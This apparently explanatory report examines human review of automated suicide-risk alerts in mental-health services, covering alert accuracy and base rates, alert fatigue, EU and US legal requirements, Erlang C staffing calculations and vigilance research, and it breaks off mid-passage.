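# Human review of automated risk alerts in mental-health services: alert fatigue, response-time targets and staff workload

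## What an automated risk alert is and what its reviewer does

An automated risk alert is a message that software sends to the staff of a mental-health service when someone in their care may be at risk of suicide or other serious harm. Hospitals, community clinics, crisis lines and therapy apps all use these alerts. The software sends one when a score or an answer reaches a set threshold. A member of staff, the reviewer, then reads it and decides what to do. Services use human reviewers because the software flags some people who are in no danger and misses some who are. Whether reviewers catch these errors depends on how many alerts they receive, how much information and time they have for each one, and what they have the authority to do.

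### From trigger to record

Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, describe the full route of an alert in a mental-health chatbot called Sona. The trigger is a user's report of some thoughts of death in an in-app questionnaire. In the delivery stage, the software shows the user a pop-up with crisis-line details and posts a message in the clinical team's chat channel. The first clinician to take the case puts an "eyes" emoji on the message so that colleagues know someone has it. This is acknowledgement, and it comes before anyone has done anything for the user.

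The clinician then reviews the alert but has little to decide at this stage, because under Sona's protocol every alert leads to an attempt to reach the person (outreach). The clinician telephones first. If nobody answers, the clinician emails a list of crisis services, and the team tries up to three more calls over the next three days. Outreach becomes contact only when the person replies, and an assessment cannot begin until then. If the person's answers suggest immediate danger, the team escalates the case, which means passing it to someone with more authority or means to act. A colleague calls the person's emergency contact, and the team can ask local services to check on the person at home. The clinician records every attempt and its result, and the software repeats its prompts until the entry is complete.

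Each of these steps has its own clock, and each can fail while the others work.

| Step | What its clock measures | One way it fails alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | From the person's words or act to the software's flag | The threshold is too high |
| Delivery | From the flag to a reviewer's screen | The message lands in a channel with nobody on shift |
| Acknowledgement | From arrival to a click, emoji or reset | Someone clears the alert unread |
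| Review | From opening the alert to a decision | The reviewer cannot see what set it off |
| Outreach | From the decision to the first attempt | The call waits behind other work |
| Contact | From the first attempt to a reply | The phone number is out of date |
| Assessment | From the reply to a finished set of questions | The person declines, or plays things down |
| Escalation | From the assessment to the arrival of help | The crisis team has nobody to send |
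| Record | From any action to its written entry | The entry reads "done" after an unanswered call |

A service's reported response time depends on when timing starts and stops. Sona's software processes a conversation only after it has ended, so a person who mentions suicide early in a long chat waits before any alert exists. Glasner and colleagues measure the time from detection to the first outreach attempt, whether or not anyone answers, so their figure excludes the wait before detection. A response-time target is a set limit on the time between an alert and a defined staff action, so it also doesn't cover delays before the alert or after that action.

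### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is an answer on a questionnaire. The PHQ-9 is a nine-item form that clinics use to measure depression, and its ninth item asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being "better off dead or of hurting yourself in some way". Answers run from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and at Sona any answer of 1 or more raises an alert. The reviewer knows exactly what triggered the alert. But the item combines passive thoughts of death with thoughts of self-harm and does not cover intent or plans, so someone who sometimes wishes not to wake up but would never act on it can score the same as someone with a plan.

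A second kind of trigger is a classifier, software that sorts text into categories. Sona uses a large language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, instructed to flag evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others in the finished transcript. The model also receives summaries of earlier conversations as background, but these cannot raise an alert by themselves. The hard cases are indirect statements, such as a person writing that the family would manage better without them. The message doesn't mention suicide, but the classifier must still either flag it or not.

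Other models score health records instead of messages. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* (Boudreaux, Rundensteiner and colleagues, 2021) describes one that Simon and colleagues built from nearly 20 million visits by about 3 million American patients between 2009 and mid-2015. It started from 313 facts about each patient, such as diagnoses, past attempts, medication and emergency visits, and a statistical procedure kept the useful ones and gave each a weight. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of the suicides in the following 90 days. The top quarter accounted for 80%, but included five times as many visits to review. A similar model from the US Veterans Health Administration, on deaths from 2009 to 2011, did less well, with its top 5% accounting for about 28% of the suicides in a 30-day window. These results predate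 today's language models, and Simon's model used only coded entries, whereas Sona's classifier in 2026 works on free text. The reviewer of a record-scoring alert must decide whether a high score for the next three months calls for a phone call that afternoon, even though nothing has happened that day.

The last kind of alert comes from sensors on the ward. For example, a camera-based sensor in a psychiatric bedroom might alert nurses when a patient has been in the bathroom longer than a set time. Unlike a clinician reviewing chatbot alerts, the nurse can check on the patient in person, but can also silence the alert at the screen without checking.

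### The assessments, and how to measure an alert's accuracy

None of these triggers is a clinical judgement, so staff who reach the person usually ask a short set of questions. The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) has four, covering recent suicidal thoughts and any past attempt. A "yes" to any of these makes the screen positive and prompts a fifth question, about current thoughts of suicide. A "yes" to the fifth makes the result "acute positive", and a "no" makes it "nonacute positive". At Sona, a positive screen leads directly to a longer conversation about safety and, if the person agrees, a written safety plan.

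The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) makes finer distinctions. Its screening version starts with questions about a wish to be dead, then active thoughts of suicide. If the person has had such thoughts, further questions cover whether they have considered a method, have some intention of acting, or have worked out a plan. A separate question covers past suicidal behaviour and how recent it was. Services commonly treat intent, a plan or recent behaviour as grounds for urgent action. Both tools depend on what the person is willing to tell a stranger, who may have phoned without warning.

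Three measures describe how well an alert sorts people. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that raise an alert. Specificity is the share of non-cases that raise none. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true cases, and it is the measure reviewers experience day to day. Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's classifier on a public set of conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. It flagged all 58 with ongoing active suicidal thoughts (sensitivity 100%) and did not flag 307 of the 309 with no warning sign (specificity 99.4%). Of the 60 alerts, 58 were therefore correct, a positive predictive value of about 97%.

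That result does not carry over to a working service, for two reasons. First, about one conversation in six in the comparison was a true case. Where true cases are rarer, the same classifier produces more false alerts for each true one, so its positive predictive value falls even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Second, the comparison left out conversations with some warning signs but no confirmed crisis. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, reports that language models in pilot studies handled such conversations inconsistently. One model treated a remark about wondering about death lately as a philosophical question and offered no crisis information.

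An accuracy figure for alerts means little without a definition of a "true case". An alert on item 9 is nearly always right if a true case is someone who has had the thoughts that item describes, but mostly wrong if it is someone who will attempt suicide this month.

### Alert fatigue, and good reasons to ignore an alert

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention or response to alerts that people attribute to the alerts' number, repetition or poor relevance. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two mechanisms that are usually both called alert fatigue. In overload, staff receive more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort, while in desensitisation they respond less to the same alert after repeated exposure, even on a quiet day. A service would address overload by removing uninformative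 alerts or lightening the work, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

The same team tested both ideas on the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The alerts were drug warnings and routine reminders, such as those for vaccines or cancer screening, so the results apply to suicide alerts only by analogy. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance fell by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Six newly introduced reminders showed no decline over time, which counts against desensitisation, but six is a small sample. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that responses to one alert, for recruiting patients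 into a trial, fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. On this evidence, the number and repetition of alerts look like the bigger problem. However, "acceptance" meant clicking a button or opening an order form, so the records mostly capture acknowledgement.

A reviewer can also ignore an alert for a good reason. Ancker and colleagues note that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts across published studies, and that the overrides are frequently justified. A nurse who spends ten seconds on an alert known to be wrong nineteen times in twenty is drawing on experience. But people learn that an alarm is unreliable "consciously or unconsciously", as Ancker and colleagues put it, and a log of dismissed alerts doesn't show whether the nurse dismissed them through judgment or fatigue. The nurse is using judgment if they still recognise the one alert in twenty that is true, and is fatigued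 if they miss it on a busy shift but would have caught it on a quiet one.

### A testable standard for human review

Putting a person in the chain is therefore not enough. Meaningful human review is review by someone with the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different decision from the machine. The nearest legal text is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In the current wording, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

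- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output (or its silence) without enough checking
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

All this applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The article does not specify how much time a reviewer must have for each alert or how many reviewers a service must employ. It requires two people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, but has no equivalent requirement for a decision about a suicidal patient.

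Awareness is also an awkward thing to inspect. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, treats the duty as hard to enforce and faults the Act's focus on providers for neglecting design and working conditions as causes of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) makes a related point, that traditional compliance testing does not easily reach requirements of this sort. A usable standard has to look at what reviewers do. An outsider could check a service against these five conditions:

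1. Reviewers can see the answer, message or data behind an alert and can explain why it fired.
2. They spend at least as long on it as that material takes to read, including at the busiest hour.
3. On planted cases with known answers, they do better than they would by following the software every time.
4. They can dismiss an alert, raise its urgency or call in a crisis team without asking permission first, and the records show that they sometimes do.
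5. Somebody regularly reads a sample of cases that the software did not flag.

This list excludes the override rate because a rate near zero could mean either that the system is excellent or that reviewers accept its decisions without checking them. The fifth condition is easy to overlook because a reviewer who receives only alerts never sees the cases the system missed. Glasner and colleagues had clinicians look for missed cases, but only among users who had already endorsed item 9 or triggered an alert in conversation.

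### What the law requires in the EU and the US

Article 14 covers only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes software that evaluates emergency calls, sets priorities for emergency response or triages emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give as examples a chatbot that sorts contacts with emergency mental-health services by severity and urgency, and software that only warns a call-taker that a waiting call looks life-threatening and leaves the decision to them. Adding a reviewer does not take a system off the list, because under the draft human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status. The law firm Osborne Clarke reads the draft the same way in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health*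 (2026).

Outside emergencies, it is less clear whether the Act treats an alert system as high-risk. A model that scores outpatients for risk over the next three months is not obviously emergency triage. It would more probably be high-risk through medical-device law, which the Act brings in through its Annex I, if it counts as a device that needs outside assessment. The same is true of many ward sensors. A fixed rule such as "alert on any item 9 answer of 1 or more" is probably not AI under the Act, because people wrote the whole rule, and Article 14 would then not apply to it. The guidelines are a non-binding draft.

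The duties also do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page.

In the United States the rules come from the states, and most of them concern companion chatbots, which hold continuing, human-like conversations with their users. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve states with such laws. The laws are in force in New York, California and Hawaii, and take effect in the other nine states in 2027. All twelve require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services.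 Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs. Tobey and colleagues list no duty in any of the laws to have a person read the flagged conversation. Hanson suggests that lawmakers consider requiring human reviewers, and notes that the laws leave "suicidal ideation" undefined, so operators choose their own threshold.

California goes further for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) summarises a September 2026 law under which an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm can either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly with a crisis line such as 988, the national number. Most of the law's new duties start in July 2027, and the summary mentions no requirement that a human make the finding. From the same month, an earlier California law requires operators to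 report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). That figure counts referral messages shown on a screen, whether the user closes the message at once or goes on to talk with a counsellor.

A smaller group of state laws does require a professional, but for therapy. Illinois, Rhode Island and Vermont forbid anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on an app company's website. By Moen's summary, the Illinois act also bars clinicians from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". As worded, that could cover a classifier that searches patients' messages for suicidal thoughts, whether or not a person reviews its alerts, and a clinic in Illinois would want legal advice before using one.

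## How many alerts a threshold produces and how many staff a deadline needs

A service that sends risk alerts to human reviewers has to decide where to set the alert threshold and how many reviewers to schedule per shift, and the law mostly leaves both decisions to the service. The threshold and how common true crises are determine how many alerts arrive and how many of them are false. The number of alerts and the time each one takes to review then determine how many reviewers the service needs to meet a response-time target.

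### Why a very accurate detector can be wrong half the time

Positive predictive value depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of all messages (or visits, or patients) that are true cases. Bayes' rule combines them:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Positive predictive value is the number of true alerts divided by the total number of alerts. Sona's classifier achieved 100% sensitivity and 99.4% specificity in testing. If a service had a detector that accurate and 0.55% of its messages were true crises, a realistic share for remote care, then 10,000 messages would include 55 crises, and the detector would flag them all. It would also flag 0.6% of the other 9,945 messages, or about 60. The reviewer would therefore receive about 115 alerts, and the positive predictive value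 would be about 48%. It was 97% in the classifier's test, where true cases were far more common. To reach 85% at the lower base rate, the detector would need a specificity of 99.9%.

Models that score health records have a much lower positive likelihood ratio than the detector above. This ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), and multiplying the odds of a true case before the alert by it gives the odds after the alert. The detector's ratio is about 167. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of models that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm and found ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. This gap is to be expected, because a text classifier only has to recognise what somebody has just written, while a record model has to forecast an event months away. With a ratio of 10, the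 positive predictive value for suicide within a year is 0.1% in the general population. Among people treated in hospital for self-harm, it is 17% for suicide within a year of treatment, where the base rate is 2%, and 66% for repeat self-harm, where the base rate is 16%.

Shortening the forecast period increases the number of false positives for each correct prediction, because fewer events happen in a week than in a year. *Suicide risk assessment* (2026) models patients leaving psychiatric hospital and finds that false positives per correct prediction of suicide rise from about 77 over a year to 4,600 or more over a single day. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (2025) shows the same pattern in real data. The 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 34% to 45% of suicides over every period from one week to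 six months, but 1.6% of those patients died by suicide within 180 days and only 0.19% within seven days.

### A day's alerts at Kaiser Permanente

Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, calculated how many alerts such a model would produce in a large health system. They used a version of Simon and colleagues' record-scoring model that predicts suicide attempts within 90 days. They applied it to 1,408,683 mental-health visits by 254,779 patients between October 2016 and September 2017 at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which has 4.3 million members. No clinician received an alert, so the alert counts are hypothetical. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 15 minutes of review per alert.

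| Threshold | Median alerts per weekday | Range for the middle half of days | Reviewer hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 162 | 117–182 | 40.5 |
| 99th percentile | 14 | 10–18 | 3.5 |
| 99.5th percentile | 4 | 2–6 | 1 |

At the 95th percentile, sensitivity was 41.3% and positive predictive value was 6.4%. On a typical day, about 10 of the 162 alerts would have come before a suicide attempt, and the model would have missed more than half of the cases. Moving to the 99th percentile removes over 90% of the work. It must also miss more cases, but Kline-Simon and colleagues don't report sensitivity for the higher thresholds, so the number of additional missed cases is unknown.

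How far these numbers apply elsewhere depends partly on what the 0.6% attempt rate measures. The paper gives that rate for the 9,054 patients who attempted suicide within 90 days of a visit. That number is 0.6% of the visits but 3.6% of the patients, so anyone who reads 0.6% as the risk per patient will underestimate it more than fivefold.

A "95th percentile" threshold also may not flag 5% of a service's visits. About 5,400 visits took place on an average weekday, so the top 5% would be 270, but the reported number was 162. The top 1% would be 54, compared with a reported 14. A likely explanation is that the cut-off scores came from the seven health systems on which Simon's team built the model, where high scores were more common. A service that uses a threshold set elsewhere should count the alerts it produces on local records before hiring staff.

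Most of the 162 daily alerts were repeats. When Kline-Simon and colleagues counted only patients' first visits, the daily median fell from 162 to 2 at the 95th percentile, and to 0 at the two higher thresholds. The median patient made 11 visits in the year, and a patient whose record scores above the threshold one month will often still score above it the next. Alerting once per patient and then suppressing repeats for a while would save much work, though probably less than this comparison suggests, because a count of first visits leaves out patients who first cross the threshold at a later visit. Suppressing repeats could also hide that a patient is getting worse.

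A service can test such a rule on old records before using it. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (2026) does this for children in intensive care. The model scores each child every 1, 2 or 12 hours, and each alert starts a silent period of 0, 12 or 24 hours. The researchers count the alerts for each combination of scoring interval and silent period.

### Missed cases against workload

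A lower alert threshold misses fewer cases but creates more work for staff, and the extra work per additional case caught changes as the threshold falls. The veterans' study allows a rough calculation for 10,000 patients followed for 180 days after discharge, about 18 of whom would die by suicide.

| Share of patients flagged | Patients flagged | Suicides among them | Suicides missed |
|---|---|---|---|
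| Top 5% | 500 | 8 | 10 |
| Top 10% | 1,000 | 14 | 4 |
| Top 20% | 2,000 | 16 | 2 |

Flagging 10% of patients instead of 5% identifies six more of the people who would die and adds 500 reviews. The next 1,000 reviews identify two more. Whether finding those two justifies the work depends on what the reviewers would otherwise be doing and whether they can help the people they find.

Combining two detectors involves the same trade-off between missed cases and false alerts. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (2026) used records from an emergency department serving American Indian communities, where staff screening identified 17.8% of the patients who later attempted or died by suicide. A model with a low threshold identified 78.2%. Raising an alert when either the model or the screening was positive identified 79.5%, but it also flagged about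 a quarter of the patients who had no later attempt, which would overwhelm a small team. Requiring both to be positive raised the positive predictive value from 2.2% for screening alone to 5.0%, but sensitivity fell to 12.9%, so the team's shorter list would miss about seven in eight cases.

Developers can also shift this balance by changing the training data while leaving the threshold alone. Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, trained models on Maryland hospital records and kept the threshold at a predicted probability of 0.5. A model trained on equal numbers of patients who had died by suicide and living patients had a sensitivity of 79% and a positive predictive value of 1.4%. When the training data included all the living patients, sensitivity fell to 14% and positive predictive value rose to 71%. The 71% was measured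 in a sample in which one person in 436 had died by suicide. At the general-population rate of about 14 per 100,000 that Kitchen and colleagues cite, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of roughly 13%.

Since the score has no fixed meaning, a service might do better to set the threshold by the number of alerts its reviewers can handle. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents* (2025), a systematic review, suggests a similar approach, such as flagging only the top few per cent of patients each week. None of the studies it covered had examined alert burden or how to choose a threshold to fit the workflow. Although many newer models have appeared, estimates as direct as the Kaiser one are still hard to find.

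### How accurate a model must be to be worth the money

An alert system with a low positive predictive value may still be worthwhile. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, modelled American adults with a primary-care doctor. In the model, everyone above the risk threshold has a short appointment costing $76, and those who accept help receive either safety planning with follow-up calls ($96 a year) or cognitive behavioural therapy ($1,088 a year). The team assumed, based on published trials, that the calls cut the risk of a suicide attempt by 17% and the therapy by 53%. They considered an intervention cost-effective if each year of life in full health gained cost the health system $150,000 or less.

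At 95% specificity, the calls met that standard once sensitivity reached 17%, and the therapy once it reached 36%. The corresponding positive predictive values for a suicide attempt were only 0.8% and 1.7%. Such low values were enough because an attempt costs so much more than a phone call. Existing models, including Simon's, meet these minimums, but the minimums are uncertain. The 95% interval for the calls' minimum sensitivity runs from 7% to 37%, and a stricter limit of $50,000 would raise that minimum to 57%. The trials behind the assumed benefits mostly enrolled people who had come to an emergency department, often after an attempt, so people whom software picks out of a clinic list may respond differently.

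In this model, staff handle many alerts for each attempt prevented. At 95% specificity and 25% sensitivity, 100,000 patients produce about 5,000 alerts a year, and the follow-up calls prevent about six attempts and half a death. Ross and colleagues assume that each appointment costs the same however many there are, and they leave out the costs of training staff and fitting the software into clinical work. They also leave out delays that occur when reviewers are busy with false alerts.

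Researchers disagree about what to conclude. Spittal and colleagues think the models are too inaccurate to screen patients or decide who gets intensive treatment. They particularly object to the cost-effectiveness argument, because at a sensitivity below 50% most of the people who will harm themselves fall below the threshold and get no help from the scheme. They would rather offer a proper assessment and aftercare to everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm.

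Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply to earlier criticism of the same kind that a positive predictive value cannot be too low in the abstract. If the response does no harm and has other benefits, many false positives may be acceptable. They prefer models that give each patient a probability, and they recommend judging them by net benefit:

net benefit = share of patients with true alerts − share with false alerts × p ÷ (1 − p)

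Here p is the lowest risk at which the service would choose to act. At p = 1%, the service would accept up to 99 false alerts for each true one, and at p = 10%, up to nine. The Kaiser alerts, with about 15 false for each true one, are within the first limit but exceed the second. *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness* (2022) modelled the tool's use in England with a 1% risk threshold and estimated a saving of around £300 per assessed patient. The estimate is a projection from earlier data, and Fazel helped develop the tool.

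Much of this dispute depends on what follows the alert. Seyedsalehi and Fazel have the better argument when an alert leads to a postcard or a routine call, but the objection about misdirected care is hard to answer when it leads to a hospital bed or an intensive case manager. Neither calculation includes a time limit for responding. When a fixed team has to start every review within a set time, a false alert takes fifteen minutes to review and also delays the true alert behind it.

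### The Erlang C formula

Call centres have a standard way to calculate such delays, the Erlang C formula. Robbins, in *Evaluating the Performance of the Erlang Models for Call Centers*, sets it out for telephone calls, and it applies equally to alerts. Let N be the number of reviewers and s the average length of a review. Let R be the work arriving, which is alerts per hour multiplied by hours per review. The chance that a new alert finds every reviewer busy is

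P(wait) = B ÷ (A + B)

where A = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(N−1)/(N−1)! and B = (R^N/N!) × N/(N − R).

The share of alerts that a reviewer starts within a time limit T is then

1 − P(wait) × e^(−(N − R) × T/s)

For example, suppose a team of four reviewers receives 12 alerts an hour and each takes one reviewer 15 minutes. Three hours of work then arrive every hour (R = 3), and the reviewers are busy 75% of the time. A is 13 and B is 13.5, so 51% of alerts have to wait. For a ten-minute target, the exponential term is also about 0.51, so the team starts 1 − 0.51 × 0.51, or 74%, of its alerts within ten minutes. The table varies one or two of these inputs at a time.

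| Alerts per hour | Minutes per review | Reviewers | Started within 10 minutes | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | 4 | 74% | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 15 | 5 | 94% | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 15 | 4 | 27% | 52 minutes |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 12 | 4 | 78% | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 15 | 2 | 54% | 19 minutes |

When alerts rise from 12 to 15 an hour, the share for which the team of four meets the deadline falls from 74% to 27%. Four reviewers can finish at most 16 reviews an hour, so at 15 alerts they have almost no spare capacity to work off a backlog. The formula gives long-run averages, so a shift that starts with an empty queue would do better at first.

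The manager of that team could restore performance to 80% by hiring a fifth reviewer. Cutting each review from 15 minutes to 12 would raise it to 78% without adding to the wage bill. But reviewers might have used those three minutes to read the previous week's messages or ring a second number, and a dashboard that reports only when reviews start would not show that loss. A deadline can therefore reduce the quality of review even when nobody tells staff to hurry, though observation is needed to establish whether it does so in practice. Raising the threshold until the team again receives 12 alerts an hour would also restore the figure, but the dashboard would not show the cases missed as a result.

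### Bursts, nights and repeat alerts

Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently at a known average rate and wait in a single queue until any free reviewer deals with them. It also assumes a particular spread of review lengths, with many short and a few long. Robbins tested the formula against 1,000 simulated call centres with more realistic behaviour. On average it overstated the chance of waiting by 8 percentage points, mainly because real callers hang up and shorten the queue. It was least accurate with small teams and busy staff, and the smallest simulated centre had ten agents. For a four-person review team, the percentages above are therefore a guide to direction and rough size.

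Average rates are hard to predict. Robbins cites a comparison of forecast and actual volumes in 11 call-centre projects, four of which had average errors above 25%. In the worked example, an error of that size would mean 15 alerts an hour instead of 12. *Forecasting call and chat volumes at online helplines for mental health* (de Boer, Mérelle and colleagues, 2023) reports smaller errors for the Dutch suicide-prevention line, where the best models missed the next day's total by about 8% for chats and 11% for calls. However, staffing also depends on when contacts arrive during the day, and chats peaked around 8 in the evening. Chats also rose for about a week after the suicide of a well-known Dutch author, which no staffing plan could have anticipated.

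A small night shift starts a smaller share of reviews on time than a larger shift with the same workload per person. The last row of the table has half the alerts and half the reviewers of the first row, and the share started on time falls from 74% to 54%. With only two reviewers, one long case occupies half the team. Real crisis lines have similar staffing levels. *Machine-learning based routing of callers in an Israeli mental health hotline* (2022) describes a service with two people on duty in the morning and four in the late evening. The service received about seven calls an hour on average, but at least ten an hour in 28% of shifts.

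Long cases are often the serious ones. Chiang, Law and Yip (2024), in *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation*, studied Open Up, a text-based crisis service for young people in Hong Kong. Counsellors spent an average of 50 minutes on low-risk chats and 92 minutes on those they rated high-risk or crisis. Handling times in an alert queue may vary even more. If nine alerts in ten take 6 minutes and the tenth takes 96, the mean is still 15 minutes, but the average wait roughly doubles, by a standard approximation.

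Repeat contacts break the formula's assumption that requests arrive independently. At Open Up, frequent users who got no answer often sent several more requests within a short time. Chiang and colleagues estimated that repeat users made up about 40% of the traffic in November 2020. Automated alerts can cluster in the same way when one patient's record or conversation keeps crossing the threshold. Merging that patient's alerts into a single case would bring the queue closer to what the formula describes.

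The assumption that nobody leaves the queue fails differently for calls and for alerts. On Nevada's 988 line, an average of 11.3% of callers hung up before anyone answered between January and November 2025, according to *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*. An alert stays in the reviewer's queue even after the person has put the phone away or gone to sleep, so the queue gets no shorter while the person becomes harder to reach. Open Up had this problem with its chats because its software could not remove users who had given up. Counsellors had to open each abandoned request and complete a form to clear it.

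Response-time figures can also look better than they should when they leave out users who quit the queue. In a simulation of Open Up's actual staffing, users who stayed in the queue had at least an 85% chance of reaching a counsellor within ten minutes, which was the service's public pledge. But about half of those who had accepted the terms of service left without speaking to anyone.

Sorting the queue by urgency instead of order of arrival helps only if the sorting is accurate. Between October 2018 and November 2019, Open Up used a simple rule-based chatbot to ask users about their risk and move urgent cases forward. The chatbot rated 30% of its cases as high-risk or crisis, whereas counsellors gave those ratings to 1% of the cases they screened themselves. Spot checks showed that some users were overstating their condition to jump the queue, and the service suspended the chatbot.

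Chiang and colleagues concluded that neither Erlang C nor its extension for impatient callers could reasonably estimate Open Up's staffing needs. They instead used the service's records to build a simulation that included overlapping shifts, meal breaks and evening peaks. Raising the daily number of counsellors from 15 to 24 increased the share of visitors served from 37% to 55%, but once the share reached about 64%, extra staff made little difference. With the original staffing, cutting the average chat to 40 minutes increased the share served by 3%. Automatically clearing dead requests increased it by 4.1% without changing the length of chats.

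## Experiments and hotline studies on how people treat unreliable warnings

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people do not work equally well throughout a shift. Attention drops during a long watch, and people's response to a warning depends on how often earlier warnings were right. A staffing formula leaves out these effects when it counts the fortieth review of a shift as equal to the first. Most of this research used students and artificial tasks, but a few studies followed trained child-protection hotline staff who could see a fallible risk score while making real decisions.

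### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators were missing submarines on their screens, although they were trained and clearly motivated. Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force with a laboratory task, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and reported when it skipped a step, which it did 12 times in 20 minutes. Detection fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. A half-hour break fully restored detection, and a telephone message urging people to try harder also improved it sharply. Telling them beforehand to be on high alert at certain moments made no difference.

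Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments confirmed it, but some did not. The National Academies chapter cites studies in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and their performance declined little or not at all, although they missed signals throughout. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) note that one influential 1963 experiment was designed to explain the fall in detections, although its researchers had not observed one.

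Software does the watching for most alert reviewers, so few of them are in the radar operator's position. The closest match is a nurse at a ward sensor screen on a quiet night. Another finding applies better to a busy alert queue: people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, regardless of hours worked. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an imitation baggage-screening task in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Other teams have found the same effect in searches for road hazards and skin lesions. Trained radiologists and airport security staff show it too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

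Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes some of the misses to a motor habit, in which people who repeatedly answer "nothing here" start giving that answer too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which either 10% or 50% of trials contained a target. They attribute most of the misses to drifting attention.

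True cases are rare in many alert queues. In the Kaiser Permanente calculation, they made up about one alert in 16 at the lowest threshold. People in laboratory search experiments perform badly when targets are that rare. But they look at each picture for seconds, while a reviewer reads a record for minutes, and nobody seems to have measured whether slower reading protects against this poor performance.

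### A stricter criterion or poorer discrimination

A reviewer who misses more true cases late in a shift may have become worse at telling true alerts from false ones. Alternatively, the reviewer may be just as good at telling them apart but now wants more evidence before acting. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by counting false alarms as well as hits. Here a hit is a true alert that the reviewer acts on, and a false alarm is a false alert that the reviewer acts on. The theory has two measures:

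discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a stricter criterion. The table shows an invented reviewer whose hit rate falls from 80% to 60% for each reason in turn.

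| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 60% | 7.6% | 1.68 | 0.59 |
| Later, with poorer discrimination | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

An audit that counted only missed cases would give the same result for both later rows. *Beyond detection rate* criticizes attention research in general for this problem, since many studies report only the share of targets that people detect.

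A stricter criterion is not always a mistake. Someone who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should act when the evidence is more likely to come from a true case than from a false one by at least this factor:

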